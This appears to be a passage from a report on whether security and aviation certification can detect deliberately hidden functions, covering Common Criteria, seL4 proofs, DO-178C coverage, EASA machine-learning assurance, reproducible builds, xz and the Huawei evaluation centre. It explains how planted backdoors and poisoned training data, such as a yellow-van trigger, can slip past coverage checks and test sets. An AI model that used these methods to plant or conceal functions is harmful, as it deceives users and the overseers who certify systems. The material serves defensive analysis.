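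A master password, however, is clearly a bypass. At EAL2 and above, an evaluator who finds one should fail the product. But the developer writes the architecture description, just as it writes the list of functions under Russia's Order 76, and could leave the password out.

### What the rules take for granted about the developer

Work unit ADV_ARC.1-4 shows most clearly that the method relies on the developer's good faith. It defines self-protection as the ability of the security functions to resist manipulation "from external entities", and under it the evaluator considers tampering by "untrusted active entities". These include a user who sends malformed input, but not the company that wrote the code.

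Other rules support the same conclusion. According to the methodology, an evaluator at EAL1 can expect no evidence for measuring how accurate the interface descriptions are. The Swedish certifier, FMV, tells evaluators to verify that a developer's contribution to the vulnerability analysis is "reasonable". This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it is weak at detecting a careful lie.

As a precaution, the developer must hand over source code in the form that its programmers use, partly to increase confidence that the product came from that code. From EAL3 up, evaluators also check security at the developer's site, including measures that concern staff. These checks might have helped against the intruder who altered ScreenOS, and they might stop a single dishonest employee. They would do little if management had ordered the planted function, since management also runs the site and writes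 the documents.

So a certificate gives reasonable evidence that a product has no functions the developer forgot or failed to notice, but whether it rules out deliberately hidden functions depends on whether an evaluator happened to look where they were hidden.

### Formal models and machine-checked proof

At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer must write a formal model of selected security policies. EAL7 adds a formal functional specification, a formal description of the high-level design, and a proof that the two correspond. According to Common Criteria, EAL7 is practical only for products with tightly focused security functions. Evaluators have little common guidance at this level. For the formal functional specification, the methodology refers them to their national scheme.

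A proof at EAL7 covers behaviour that the design describes. The evaluator relies on a mapping between the detailed design and the source code, but nobody has to prove that mapping. The proof could therefore be correct even if someone had planted a branch that appears only in the source code.

The seL4 project closed that gap for one program. seL4 is a small kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports a proof that connects an abstract specification of the kernel to its 8,700 lines of C code. A program called Isabelle checked every step.

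The property they proved is called refinement. If *B*(*S*) is the set of behaviours that the specification allows and *B*(*C*) is the set of behaviours that the C code can produce, refinement means

*B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*).

In other words, the code never does anything that the specification doesn't allow. Suppose somebody added a branch to seL4 that gave full rights to any program that supplied a certain number. That behaviour would be in *B*(*C*) but not in *B*(*S*), so the proof would fail. The proof covers every input, so it would fail no matter how rare the trigger was or how innocent the code looked.

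This result does establish "nothing else", but the whole effort took about 20 person-years, roughly 11 of them on proof work specific to seL4. Testing found 16 defects in the C code and the proof then found another 144, which gives some idea of what ordinary testing misses.

The 2009 proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) later removed most of the reliance on the compiler by proving that the executable matches the C code. The hardware assumption is harder to remove, and a processor with a planted function could break every guarantee even if the kernel ran as specified.

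The specification also limits what the proof can establish. If the specification wrongly allows something dangerous, the proof does not rule it out. Some specifications leave a choice open, such as which of several free memory addresses to return, and a dishonest implementer could use that choice as a covert channel. Timing can also serve as a covert channel, and a specification of results does not describe it. The proof covers only the kernel, so a firewall built on seL4 could still have a master password in its login program, although the kernel could keep that program from reaching data it had no right to access.

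### The standard as an argument

Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, asked whether meeting the Common Criteria justifies people's confidence in a product. They rewrote the standard as a single argument. Its top-level claim was that the product correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise the risk to assets. They placed the standard's objectives under that claim, its requirements under the objectives, and the evidence that each requirement calls for at the bottom.

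Graydon then searched the argument for hidden assumptions, fallacies, vague terms and missing evidence, and noted 173 problems. He checked each one against the original text and discarded 52, mostly because the rewriting had introduced them. Of the remaining 121, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 were other issues, mainly vagueness.

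Several of the issues bear directly on hidden functions:

- The standard does not require structural coverage, which is the share of a program's statements or branches that tests have exercised. A branch with a master password could therefore go unrun, and nobody would have to explain why.
- There is no complete proof that the product came from the source code that the evaluator examined. At several levels the developer must show that it *could* generate the product automatically from that code, but not that it did.
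- At EAL7, nothing requires anyone to check the proofs with a suitable tool, or to show that the tool works.
- The word "tested" has no definition at EAL3 to EAL5. The methodology of the time accepted an interface as covered if the developer had linked it to a test.

The missing coverage requirement seems the most important of these, partly because it would be easy to fix. Graydon and Kelly point out that tools for measuring coverage are readily available and that developers of safety software use them routinely. They recommend requiring minimum coverage at each level.

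The total of 121 issues should be read with some caution, and it does not measure how many bad products passed evaluation. One person with no particular expertise in security made the judgments over several weeks. The study also did not examine the methodology, which fills some of the gaps, and Graydon and Kelly accept that experienced evaluators may apply the standard well despite its flaws.

They studied the 2009 text, parts of which have since changed. The 2022 edition has an optional family of requirements, ALC_TDA, for the files and tools the developer uses to build the product, but none of the seven levels includes it. The test families at each level are still coverage, depth, functional tests and independent tests, so the gap in structural coverage probably remains.

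### Two flaws in certified Infineon chips

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and login keys. Evaluators have examined these chips repeatedly and at high levels, so two serious flaws in them are a useful test of evaluation. Both were mistakes, and there is no evidence that anyone planted them.

Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) described the earlier flaw, known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. It affected RSA keys, whose security depends on two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, that nobody else can guess. To save time, Infineon's software generated only primes of the form

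*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is a fixed product of small primes and only *k* and *a* vary. This left far fewer possibilities than there should have been. A 256-bit prime, for instance, had only about 99 bits of real randomness. Anyone with the public key could use the structure to work out the private one. For the common 2,048-bit keys, the researchers estimated that this would take at most about 140 processor-years, or $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing.

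The flaw had been in certified devices, some of them at EAL5+, since at least 2012, and it affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers found it without the source code, by generating large numbers of keys and studying their statistics. Unlike the altered random number generator in ScreenOS, this flaw left a statistical pattern in every key, so black-box testing could find it.

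Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published the other flaw, *EUCLEAK*, in 2024. It affected a type of digital signature called ECDSA. To sign a message with hash *h*, the chip picks a secret random number *k*, derives a value *r* from it, and computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹ (*h* + *r* · *d*) mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Since *h*, *r* and *s* are also public, anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the equation and find the key:

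*d* = *r*⁻¹ (*s* · *k* − *h*) mod *n*.

The time Infineon's software took to compute *k*⁻¹ depended on secret values. Roche used a probe close to the chip to measure its electromagnetic emissions while it signed, and recovered the key. The attack requires physical access to the device and specialised equipment. The affected products included YubiKey 5 login keys with older software.

According to Roche, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level of vulnerability analysis. If those evaluations had been independent, and each had had a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be

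0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2 per cent. Either the chance of finding it was very low each time or, more likely, the evaluations were far from independent. Certification encourages reuse. A maker of identity cards can build on a certified chip, and the evaluator of the card then relies on much of the earlier work. In the 2022 edition, as a transition guide by atsec (2024) explains, there are separate requirements for such composite products, including one on whether weaknesses are exploitable in the combined product. Eighty certificates may therefore represent a much smaller number of fresh looks at the same piece of code.

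These failures occurred where the Common Criteria is strongest. Key generation and signing were declared security functions in small products, examined by specialists who were supposed to assume a highly capable attacker. The current methodology includes key leakage through timing or electromagnetic emissions as an example of a bypass that the developer must address. If repeated evaluations can miss an accidental flaw in a declared function, it is hard to be confident that they would find a function someone had deliberately hidden elsewhere.

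We cannot calculate a rate of missed flaws from these two cases, because nobody knows how many flaws evaluators found and had fixed before the chips went on sale. Nemec and colleagues conclude that keeping a design secret delays the discovery of flaws, even when experts have analysed and certified it. Outsiders eventually found both flaws, and might have found them sooner if the designs had been public.

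### Compliance testing and open-ended analysis

The American scheme has largely moved away from the assurance levels and relies on protection profiles, which are standard security targets for a type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones. Each profile comes with specific activities for the evaluator. For example, if the profile requires a lock after a set number of wrong passwords, it also describes how to test this.

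The 2022 edition formally adopted a strict version of this approach, called exact conformance. According to the Common Criteria foreword, the evaluation may not go beyond the scope of the profile that the product claims to meet. A developer who claims exact conformance cannot add a more demanding vulnerability analysis to the package. An ISO guide to the new edition, ISO/IEC (2022), distinguishes this "specification-based" approach from the "attack-based" one, in which the evaluator may look for any weakness.

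With compliance testing, two laboratories should reach the same result, buyers can compare products, and the work is quicker and cheaper. Open-ended analysis depends on the evaluator's skill and available time. Graydon and Kelly complain that the older text asked for "focused" or "methodical" vulnerability analysis without defining either word, so it is hard to know how much confidence the result deserves.

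Compliance testing does little to detect hidden functions. The list of tests is public and is the same for every product of a type, so a saboteur can read it and choose a trigger that none of the tests will use. This fits the American reports that Barabanov and colleagues reviewed, in which penetration tests based on the developer's own evidence were very rare. Compliance testing can confirm that the expected functions are present, which may be all that many buyers need.

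The European Union has kept the attack-based approach. The European Commission set up the EU's certification scheme, the EUCC, in Implementing Regulation 2024/482. The scheme has applied since 27 February 2025 and replaces the separate national schemes. Evaluations begun under those schemes had until February 2026 to finish, so new certificates for products within the EUCC's scope are now issued under the EUCC.

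The EUCC has two assurance levels, which depend on the strength of the vulnerability analysis. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. Vulnerability analysis draws on the source code only from AVA_VAN.3 upwards. This matters for undocumented functions because the evaluator may never see the code at "substantial", while at "high" she has access to it but may read only a sample. The scheme normally reserves the two most demanding analyses for certain kinds of product, chiefly smart cards and similar secure hardware. Evaluators missed ROCA and EUCLEAK in products of this kind, even though they are small enough to study closely.

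## How does aviation certification look for functions that no requirement explains?

Aviation authorities expect developers to show that tests have run every part of an aircraft's more critical software, which none of the seven Common Criteria levels requires. The authorities also expect an explanation for any part that the tests missed. The method comes from DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and that its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes as ED-12C.

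The developer's staff do most of the checking, and a certifier such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews their evidence. DO-178C is a safety standard, so it focuses less on sabotage than on mistakes that could endanger a flight.

Early in a project, engineers assess what could happen if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, and the level determines how much structural coverage the tests must achieve:

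| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people on board | Statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

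Statement coverage means that the tests run every statement at least once. Decision coverage means that the tests make every decision, such as an "if", come out both true and false. A decision may combine several conditions, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) means that the tests also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

### From requirements to code and back

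The developer begins with high-level requirements, which describe what the software should do. Engineers refine these into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They then link every requirement to the code that carries it out, which helps to show that the programmers left nothing out. They also link every piece of code back to a requirement, which helps to show that the programmers added nothing extra.

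On their own, the links between requirements and code are weak evidence against a planted function. A person decides what each link connects, and often links a requirement to a whole procedure. A reviewer who sees that the procedure has a legitimate purpose may not notice an extra condition inside it.

Next, testers write tests from the requirements. They can test the complete system, a group of modules or a single module, but they always take the inputs and expected result from a requirement, not from the code. If they wrote tests from the code, they could add one that ran the unexplained branch, and no gap in test coverage would remain.

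A tool records which code runs during requirements-based tests. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, either the requirements are incomplete or the software does something beyond them, as George Romanski, then at the verification company Verocel, explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Measuring this coverage also gives testers an agreed stopping point. A research report for the FAA states only that coverage analysis "supports" the demonstration that unintended functions are absent.

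### A decision with an extra condition

Suppose a requirement states that an aircraft's thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forward to slow it after landing, may deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has raised a lever. A programmer could write:

```
if on_ground and lever_up:
    deploy_reversers()
```

Now suppose someone plants a third condition:

```
if (on_ground and lever_up) or service_code == 7291:
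    deploy_reversers()
```

Testers who know only the requirement might write these three tests:

| Test | On the ground | Lever up | Service code is 7291 | Reversers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |

Test 1 runs every statement, so statement coverage is complete. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision both true and false, so decision coverage is complete too. The planted condition would therefore leave no coverage gap at levels B and C.

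At level A, coverage analysis would show a gap in the tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, and their outcomes differ, so that condition affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the lever. But no pair of tests shows the service code changing the outcome. That would take a test like number 3 with the code set to 7291, and no requirement gives anyone a reason to write it. Software that could deploy the reversers in flight would normally be at level A, so somebody would have to account for the gap.

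For a decision with *n* independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination needs 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024. Needing fewer tests makes the check practical but leaves most combinations untested.

A planted function is easier to catch if it has its own statement. In the login procedure used to illustrate the Russian levels, the master password had its own branch, so statement coverage would expose it even at level C.

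Coverage might also have exposed the faulty random number generator in ScreenOS, since a coverage tool would have marked the skipped loop as unreached.

### Accounting for unreached code

NASA's software engineering handbook gives four explanations for a coverage gap. Rapita Systems, a company that sells coverage tools, matches each with a remedy:

| Explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The code does something necessary that no requirement mentions | Add the requirement and tests for it |
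| A requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test for it | Add the test |
| No requirement explains the code, and the software doesn't need it (extraneous or dead code) | Remove the code |
| The code is for another configuration of the product (deactivated code) | Show that a configuration exists in which it runs |

DO-178C defines dead code more narrowly, as code that a development error left in the product, that no requirement explains, and that cannot run in any operational configuration. The wider term, extraneous code, covers anything that no requirement explains. The service code in the example is extraneous but not dead, because anyone who knows the number can run it.

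Deactivated code is in the product by design. It may control a radar that only some airlines buy, or belong to a reused older component. DO-178C allows it to stay, but the developer must show that it cannot run by accident where it is not meant to.

A dishonest developer might be able to use this exception by describing the service code as a tool for mechanics, writing a requirement for it and calling it deactivated in flight. Evidence that the crew could not enter 7291 by accident would not rule out an attacker entering it on purpose. But the developer would have had to document the function, so an engineer or the authority could object to it.

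At levels A and B, someone other than the programmer must verify the coverage results. Like the site checks in the Common Criteria, this independent check helps much less if the managers are dishonest.

### Hidden functions that leave no gap

A planted function can avoid creating a gap if it uses the same code as required behaviour. Imagine that the software decides whether the aircraft is on the ground by comparing the weight on its wheels with a threshold, which it looks up in a table:

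```
if wheel_weight > threshold[mode] and lever_up:
    deploy_reversers()
```

The requirements describe modes 1 to 8, but somebody adds a mode 9 to the table, with a threshold of −1. The measured weight is never below zero, so in mode 9 the software always treats the aircraft as on the ground. Tests in mode 1 can run every statement and show that both conditions affect the result, which completes coverage at level A even though no test has run the planted function.

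DO-178C also requires checks on data files that affect how software behaves, so a careful reviewer might ask what mode 9 is for, although the coverage results would give her no reason to look there.

Accidental functions can go undetected in the same way. In the GNU remote-login flaw, both programs used ordinary functions that requirements could have explained and tests could have run. Coverage shows which code ran but gives little information about inputs that nobody tried.

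The compiler can also introduce differences, so at level A the developer must examine any code in the executable that does not correspond directly to the source. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, a 2015 paper, reports that this had been difficult because few tools supported it. The check could catch a compiler that added a branch to every build, like the one in the Russian example.

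### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In December 2015 the FAA held a workshop to look for a simpler basis for approving aircraft systems. A working group of regulators, companies and researchers developed the result, three "overarching properties", and finished the current wording in April 2019. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them:

- **Intent** means that the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, judged against what everyone with a legitimate say wants from it, including regulators.
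- **Correctness** means that the product does what this description requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity** means that any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable impact.

An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. Innocuity is therefore a weaker claim than the absence of undocumented functions. If *P* is the set of all parts of a product and *R* is the set of parts that its description requires, a claim of absence is

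*P* \ *R* = ∅,

which means that nothing is left once you take away the required parts. Innocuity allows leftover parts, provided that none of them has an unacceptable impact.

Holloway gives two reasons for allowing functions that no requirement explains. First, developers often reuse existing components and need only some of their functions. A navigation program, for example, may use three of the 40 functions in a mathematical library. Removing the other 37 would create a new, less familiar version of the library, while leaving them in may be harmless. Second, Innocuity provides an extra check on "derived requirements", which come from design decisions and not from refining a higher requirement. For example, an engineer who decides to store sensor readings in a buffer must then specify what happens when the buffer is full.

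Innocuity is easier to achieve than absence, but it still takes a thorough search, because the rules for demonstrating the properties require the safety assessment to address all of the implementation. Assessors can't judge the impact of a part they haven't found, so a planted function that leaves no coverage gap could escape this check too.

The property also covers only safety. The service code clearly fails it, because deploying the reversers in flight could destroy the aircraft. But a function that secretly sent passengers' names to the manufacturer might pass. The Russian definition focuses instead on harm to data.

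Holloway describes the claim that the three properties are enough as an assumption that nobody has conclusively demonstrated. European case studies in 2018 found deficiencies in the working group's proposed criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, and the group turned to requiring an explicit argument in each case. Holloway's account is not official guidance.

### Learned components

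Traceability depends on an engineer being able to ask which requirement a piece of code serves, and she cannot do this with the weights of a trained model. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft standard for machine learning in aviation, a machine-developed detailed design does not trace directly to functional needs. Structural coverage also helps little, because processing a single image may run nearly every line of the software that applies the weights.

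The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative in a concept paper in March 2024. It keeps ordinary requirements for the system as a whole but adds "learning assurance" for the learned component. Learning assurance is a planned, systematic effort to show, with adequate confidence, that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and perform well enough on data it has not seen (generalisation) and under all foreseeable conditions (robustness).

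The developer has to define the conditions in which the component will operate. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned component, and both constrain the data. For a camera system that locates runways, the operational design domain might specify the runway's distance and width, the angle of approach, the light and the weather.

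*Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn such a domain into requirements for data. The developer lists the attributes that matter, labels each sample with them, and collects enough samples to cover the domain, including rare cases at its edges. The developer then divides the data into a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to help choose settings, and a test set to measure performance on data not used in training.

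This resembles structural coverage, except that the developer looks for untested regions of the domain instead of unreached code. If the runway system has five attributes and the developer divides each into six bands, there are 6⁵, or 7,776, combinations to cover. The developer can then fill or explain any empty combination. But the list contains only attributes that somebody thought of. For example, the model might give a wrong position whenever a yellow van stands beside the runway. If nobody listed vehicles as an attribute, the developer could cover all 7,776 combinations without a single photograph of a yellow van.

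Mattioli and colleagues suggest that the training data could serve as detailed requirements for the model's behaviour. This approach makes sense when nobody can write the rules by hand, but planted functions become harder to define. If a saboteur adds photographs of yellow vans with false runway positions to the training set, a model that learns this mistake has followed its detailed requirements. Somebody would have to check the data against a higher requirement, such as "locate the runway correctly", to find the error.

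Mattioli and colleagues warn that validly demonstrating performance may need a huge test set, in the worst case millions of samples. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving developers only limited guidance on defining the two domains and tracing the neural network back to them.

### Unintended behaviour

EASA's concept paper lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges of machine learning. It does not assume that developers can always inspect a model well enough to show that such behaviour is absent. One of the paper's four building blocks, safety risk mitigation, addresses the risk that remains when they cannot.

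For example, ordinary software could compare the camera's runway position with satellite navigation and reject it if the two differ by more than a set distance. This check would limit the harm that unintended behaviour in the model could do, which is close to the idea of innocuity, but it would not show that the model has no such behaviour. It would work against the yellow van as well as against an ordinary error, as long as it did not depend on the same model. Errors within the permitted distance would still get through.

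The draft standard also aims to limit unintended behaviour at the level of the system. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, it takes a performance-based approach, in which safety means meeting set thresholds and accepting some errors. That seems reasonable for ordinary errors, which tests can count. A rare trigger is different. If it appears in one image in a million, a random test set of 10,000 images has a chance of

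1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 per cent, of including it. Even then, a single wrong answer might fall within the accepted error rate.

### Limits on use, and the state of the rules in 2026

Because of these uncertainties, EASA and the drafters of the standard restrict where developers may use learned components. The limits depend partly on the type of learning. Supervised models learn from examples paired with the desired answers, unsupervised models learn from examples without those answers, and reinforcement learning models learn by trial and error from rewards.

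Under the 2024 concept paper, EASA initially accepts supervised learning in aircraft only up to level C, and unsupervised learning only at level D. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. Models that could cause a catastrophic or hazardous failure are therefore excluded for now. Those failures correspond to levels A and B, where DO-178C's coverage requirements are strictest.

The draft standard from SAE International (ARP6983) and EUROCAE (ED-324) also stops at level C for aircraft. It covers only supervised learning and excludes models that continue to learn in service. The restriction to supervised learning would exclude most large language models, since developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train them. For ground-based air traffic systems, which use different scales, the August 2025 draft goes one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit.

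The standard, ED-324, is late. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace, a news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed third edition of its concept paper. According to EASA (2026), the consultation ran until 12 August, and the new edition adds coverage of reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

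In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledged that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones. It suggested asking developers, among other things, what the system should not be used for and how they will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

The draft standard remains particularly weak on planted functions because its first edition does not cover information security. The committee has set up a separate security group, whose first report is also due at the end of 2026.

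## Is the product in use the one that was examined?

Evaluators do much of their checking on source code, but an aircraft or a firewall runs an executable. Their findings about the source apply to the installed product only if it was built from that code and nobody changed it during the build or delivery.

### From source code to the installed program

Programmers usually keep source code in a repository, a store that records every change and who made it. For each release, somebody packs a copy of the files into a source package. A build machine runs the compiler on the package, adds libraries of ready-made code, and produces the executable. The developer puts the executable on a download server, and the customer installs it and later updates it. An undocumented function can enter the product at any of these steps.

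| Step | What could go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Repository to source package | Somebody adds or changes a file | Make the package again from the repository and compare |
| Source package to executable | The compiler, a library or the build machine adds something | Rebuild the executable elsewhere and compare |
| Executable to customer | Somebody swaps the file on the server | Hash and signature |
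| Installation to later use | An update or an intruder changes the program | Compare the installed file's hash with that of the examined one |

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to withstand deliberate tampering. With an ordinary checksum, someone can alter a file and adjust a few spare bytes until the checksum matches the original. The widely used SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, so finding a second file with the same hash as a given file would take about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts.

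A hash is useful only if the customer gets the correct value from somewhere the intruder can't reach. Digital signatures address this problem by having the developer compute a signature from the hash and a private key, which anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that someone who held the developer's key approved exactly this file, but not which source code the file came from. Juniper's genuine release of ScreenOS contained a master password, which customers would not have detected by confirming that the release was genuine.

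Linking an executable to its source is harder, because two builds of the same code often differ. Compilers may record the date or the name of the folder they ran in, and some process files in whatever order the disk returns them. A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. An evaluator can then compile the code she has read and compare the result's hash with that of the product's executable. If the two files are only similar, which Russian laboratories may accept, somebody has to explain each difference, because a planted branch may take up only a few dozen bytes.

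Reproducible builds also let outsiders share the work. Suppose each of three organisations rebuilds a program, and each has a 1 per cent chance of using a compromised machine. If those chances are independent, all three machines are compromised with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. But the three organisations probably downloaded the same compiler, in which case the chances are not independent.

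### Compilers that alter what they compile

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out that a compiler can add a function to the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself, even though the function appears in no source code. Rebuilding with the same compiler would reproduce the function.

David A. Wheeler worked out a reply called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in a 2009 dissertation. It uses a second, unrelated compiler. Write *C*(*s*) for the executable that compiler *C* produces from source code *s*. A company supplies a compiler *A* with its source code *a*, and claims that *A* is what you get when *A* compiles *a*. (Compilers commonly compile themselves.) The evaluator takes the unrelated compiler *T* and computes

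*X* = *T*(*a*), then *Y* = *X*(*a*),

and compares *Y* with *A*.

*X* and *A* will differ as files because *T* translates code in its own way. But if the company's claim is true, both follow the instructions in *a*, so they should turn the same input into the same output, and *Y* should be identical to *A*. If *A* secretly adds something to new versions of itself, *Y* will lack the addition and will not match *A*.

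The method needs compilers that give the same output every time, and *T* must translate *a* correctly. *T* can be slow or have unrelated faults, as long as it doesn't contain the same planted function. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which builds much of the world's free software, and a small one that somebody had corrupted on purpose. So the method can detect the attack in practice, but it needs a second compiler that can handle the code. A match only shows that *A* corresponds to *a*, so somebody has to read *a* as well.

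### The xz release packages

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to xz, a free compression program that most Linux systems include, and found a function that could give an intruder control of the machine through its remote-login service. A contributor had planted it after spending over two years earning the maintainer's trust.

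The planted function depended on material that was in the release packages for two versions but not in the public repository. Anyone who reviewed the repository was therefore not reading exactly what the Linux distributions were compiling. Rebuilding the executable would not have helped, because everyone who started from the same release package would have got the same executable, with the planted function in it. Comparing the repository with the package, the first check in the table, was the useful one. Few people did this, partly because release packages often contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks, so the comparison turns up many harmless differences.

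Freund found the function before it had spread much beyond test versions of Linux. He noticed a symptom in the running program, and no routine check of the release had flagged it.

### The Huawei centre in Britain

The most detailed public record of an attempt to match source code with products in use concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. British phone companies had used its equipment since the mid-2000s, and in November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury under an agreement between Huawei and the British government.

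Huawei owned, ran and paid for the centre, but the centre's main duty was to satisfy GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its staff generally needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the centre. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came mostly from government and the phone companies. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), a government review had judged the centre the best way to keep complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers.

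That is far more access than a Common Criteria evaluator gets. The centre's staff of about 40 also examined one company's products year after year. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

HCSEC could not, however, show that the code it read was the code in British networks. It first tried in 2011 and failed because, as the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code, covering the features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply everything. When it delivered the code again, all the new packages contained more code than before, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). Vetted specialists with unusual access had therefore been working from incomplete code for several years.

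HCSEC and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advised the board, asked Huawei to analyse four products from different product groups. This work became a pilot. After considerable effort on both sides, one broadband product could be built repeatably to match the released version. No British company managed to install that version, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks didn't have.

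The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes what stood in the way:

- The virtual machines that Huawei used for builds were not clean at the start. Many held leftover source code from earlier builds.
- Some compilers and other tools were long out of support, and some gave different output from the same input.
- Components with apparently identical version numbers contained significant differences, and some went back to an older version when the product as a whole moved to a newer one.

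All of this can happen without bad intent, and the NCSC did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. But such a build process would have helped a saboteur, because an extra difference attracts no attention when legitimate builds already differ for reasons nobody can trace.

The board's conclusions changed over the years. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2016 report and its 2017 report both repeated the favourable verdict of 2015.

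| Report | Conclusion | Matching source and executable |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2016 | Risks to national security sufficiently mitigated | None yet |
| 2017 | Risks sufficiently mitigated | Huawei unable to repeat a build |
| 2018 | Only "limited assurance" | One of four pilot products |
| 2019 | Limited assurance, with no material progress | Checks on the pilot products unfinished |
| 2020 | Limited assurance, with some limited improvements | Eight builds |
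| 2021 | Progress on individual problems, but no overall improvement in quality | Eight builds supplied during 2020 |

The first three verdicts seem too favorable in hindsight. The 2017 report had already described the missing code and the failed builds, but the board kept its wording for another year.

The eight successful builds show that an executable can be matched to its source code even for large and untidy products. But the HCSEC Oversight Board called the work a bespoke project rather than a normal result of how Huawei built software, and the NCSC doubted it would last. The board had also warned in 2019 that a match in no way assures quality or security. Most of the faults the centre reported were basic, such as default passwords and poor handling of malformed messages, and would have been in both the source code and the executable.

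In 2019 four phone companies were running five versions of Huawei's 5G base station. Huawei said the versions belonged to a single product line, but they differed by extremely large patches, so the centre had to analyse different code for each company.

American sanctions then led Huawei to replace components in its products. The NCSC was concerned that it could no longer give enough assurance for some of these products, and in July 2020 it advised phone companies to stop buying certain equipment. In 2022 the UK government ordered 35 companies to remove Huawei from public 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*). City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, drawing on the Telegraph, reported that no oversight report had appeared since 2021. The government has since replaced the board with what it calls stronger departmental governance,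 according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. It is therefore not publicly known whether the centre ever matched all the products still in British networks.

### How updates age a certificate

A certificate covers particular versions of a product. The American and Canadian governments publish a list of cryptographic modules validated under the FIPS 140 standard. These modules are the parts of products that encrypt data and handle keys, and each entry gives the versions that the laboratory tested. If the developer changes a module, the new version is not validated until the governments' validation programme accepts it, even if the change repairs a security flaw.

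OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a large share of websites use, illustrates the delay. Its developers released version 3.1.2 in August 2023. The module from that version received its FIPS 140-3 certificate about 19 months later, in March 2025, the same month the developers stopped supporting the 3.1 series. Because they keep the module separate, customers can combine the validated module with a newer version of the rest of the library. But if the flaw is in the module itself, the customer must choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. Repairs to publicly known vulnerabilities can go through a faster procedure, but it still takes time.

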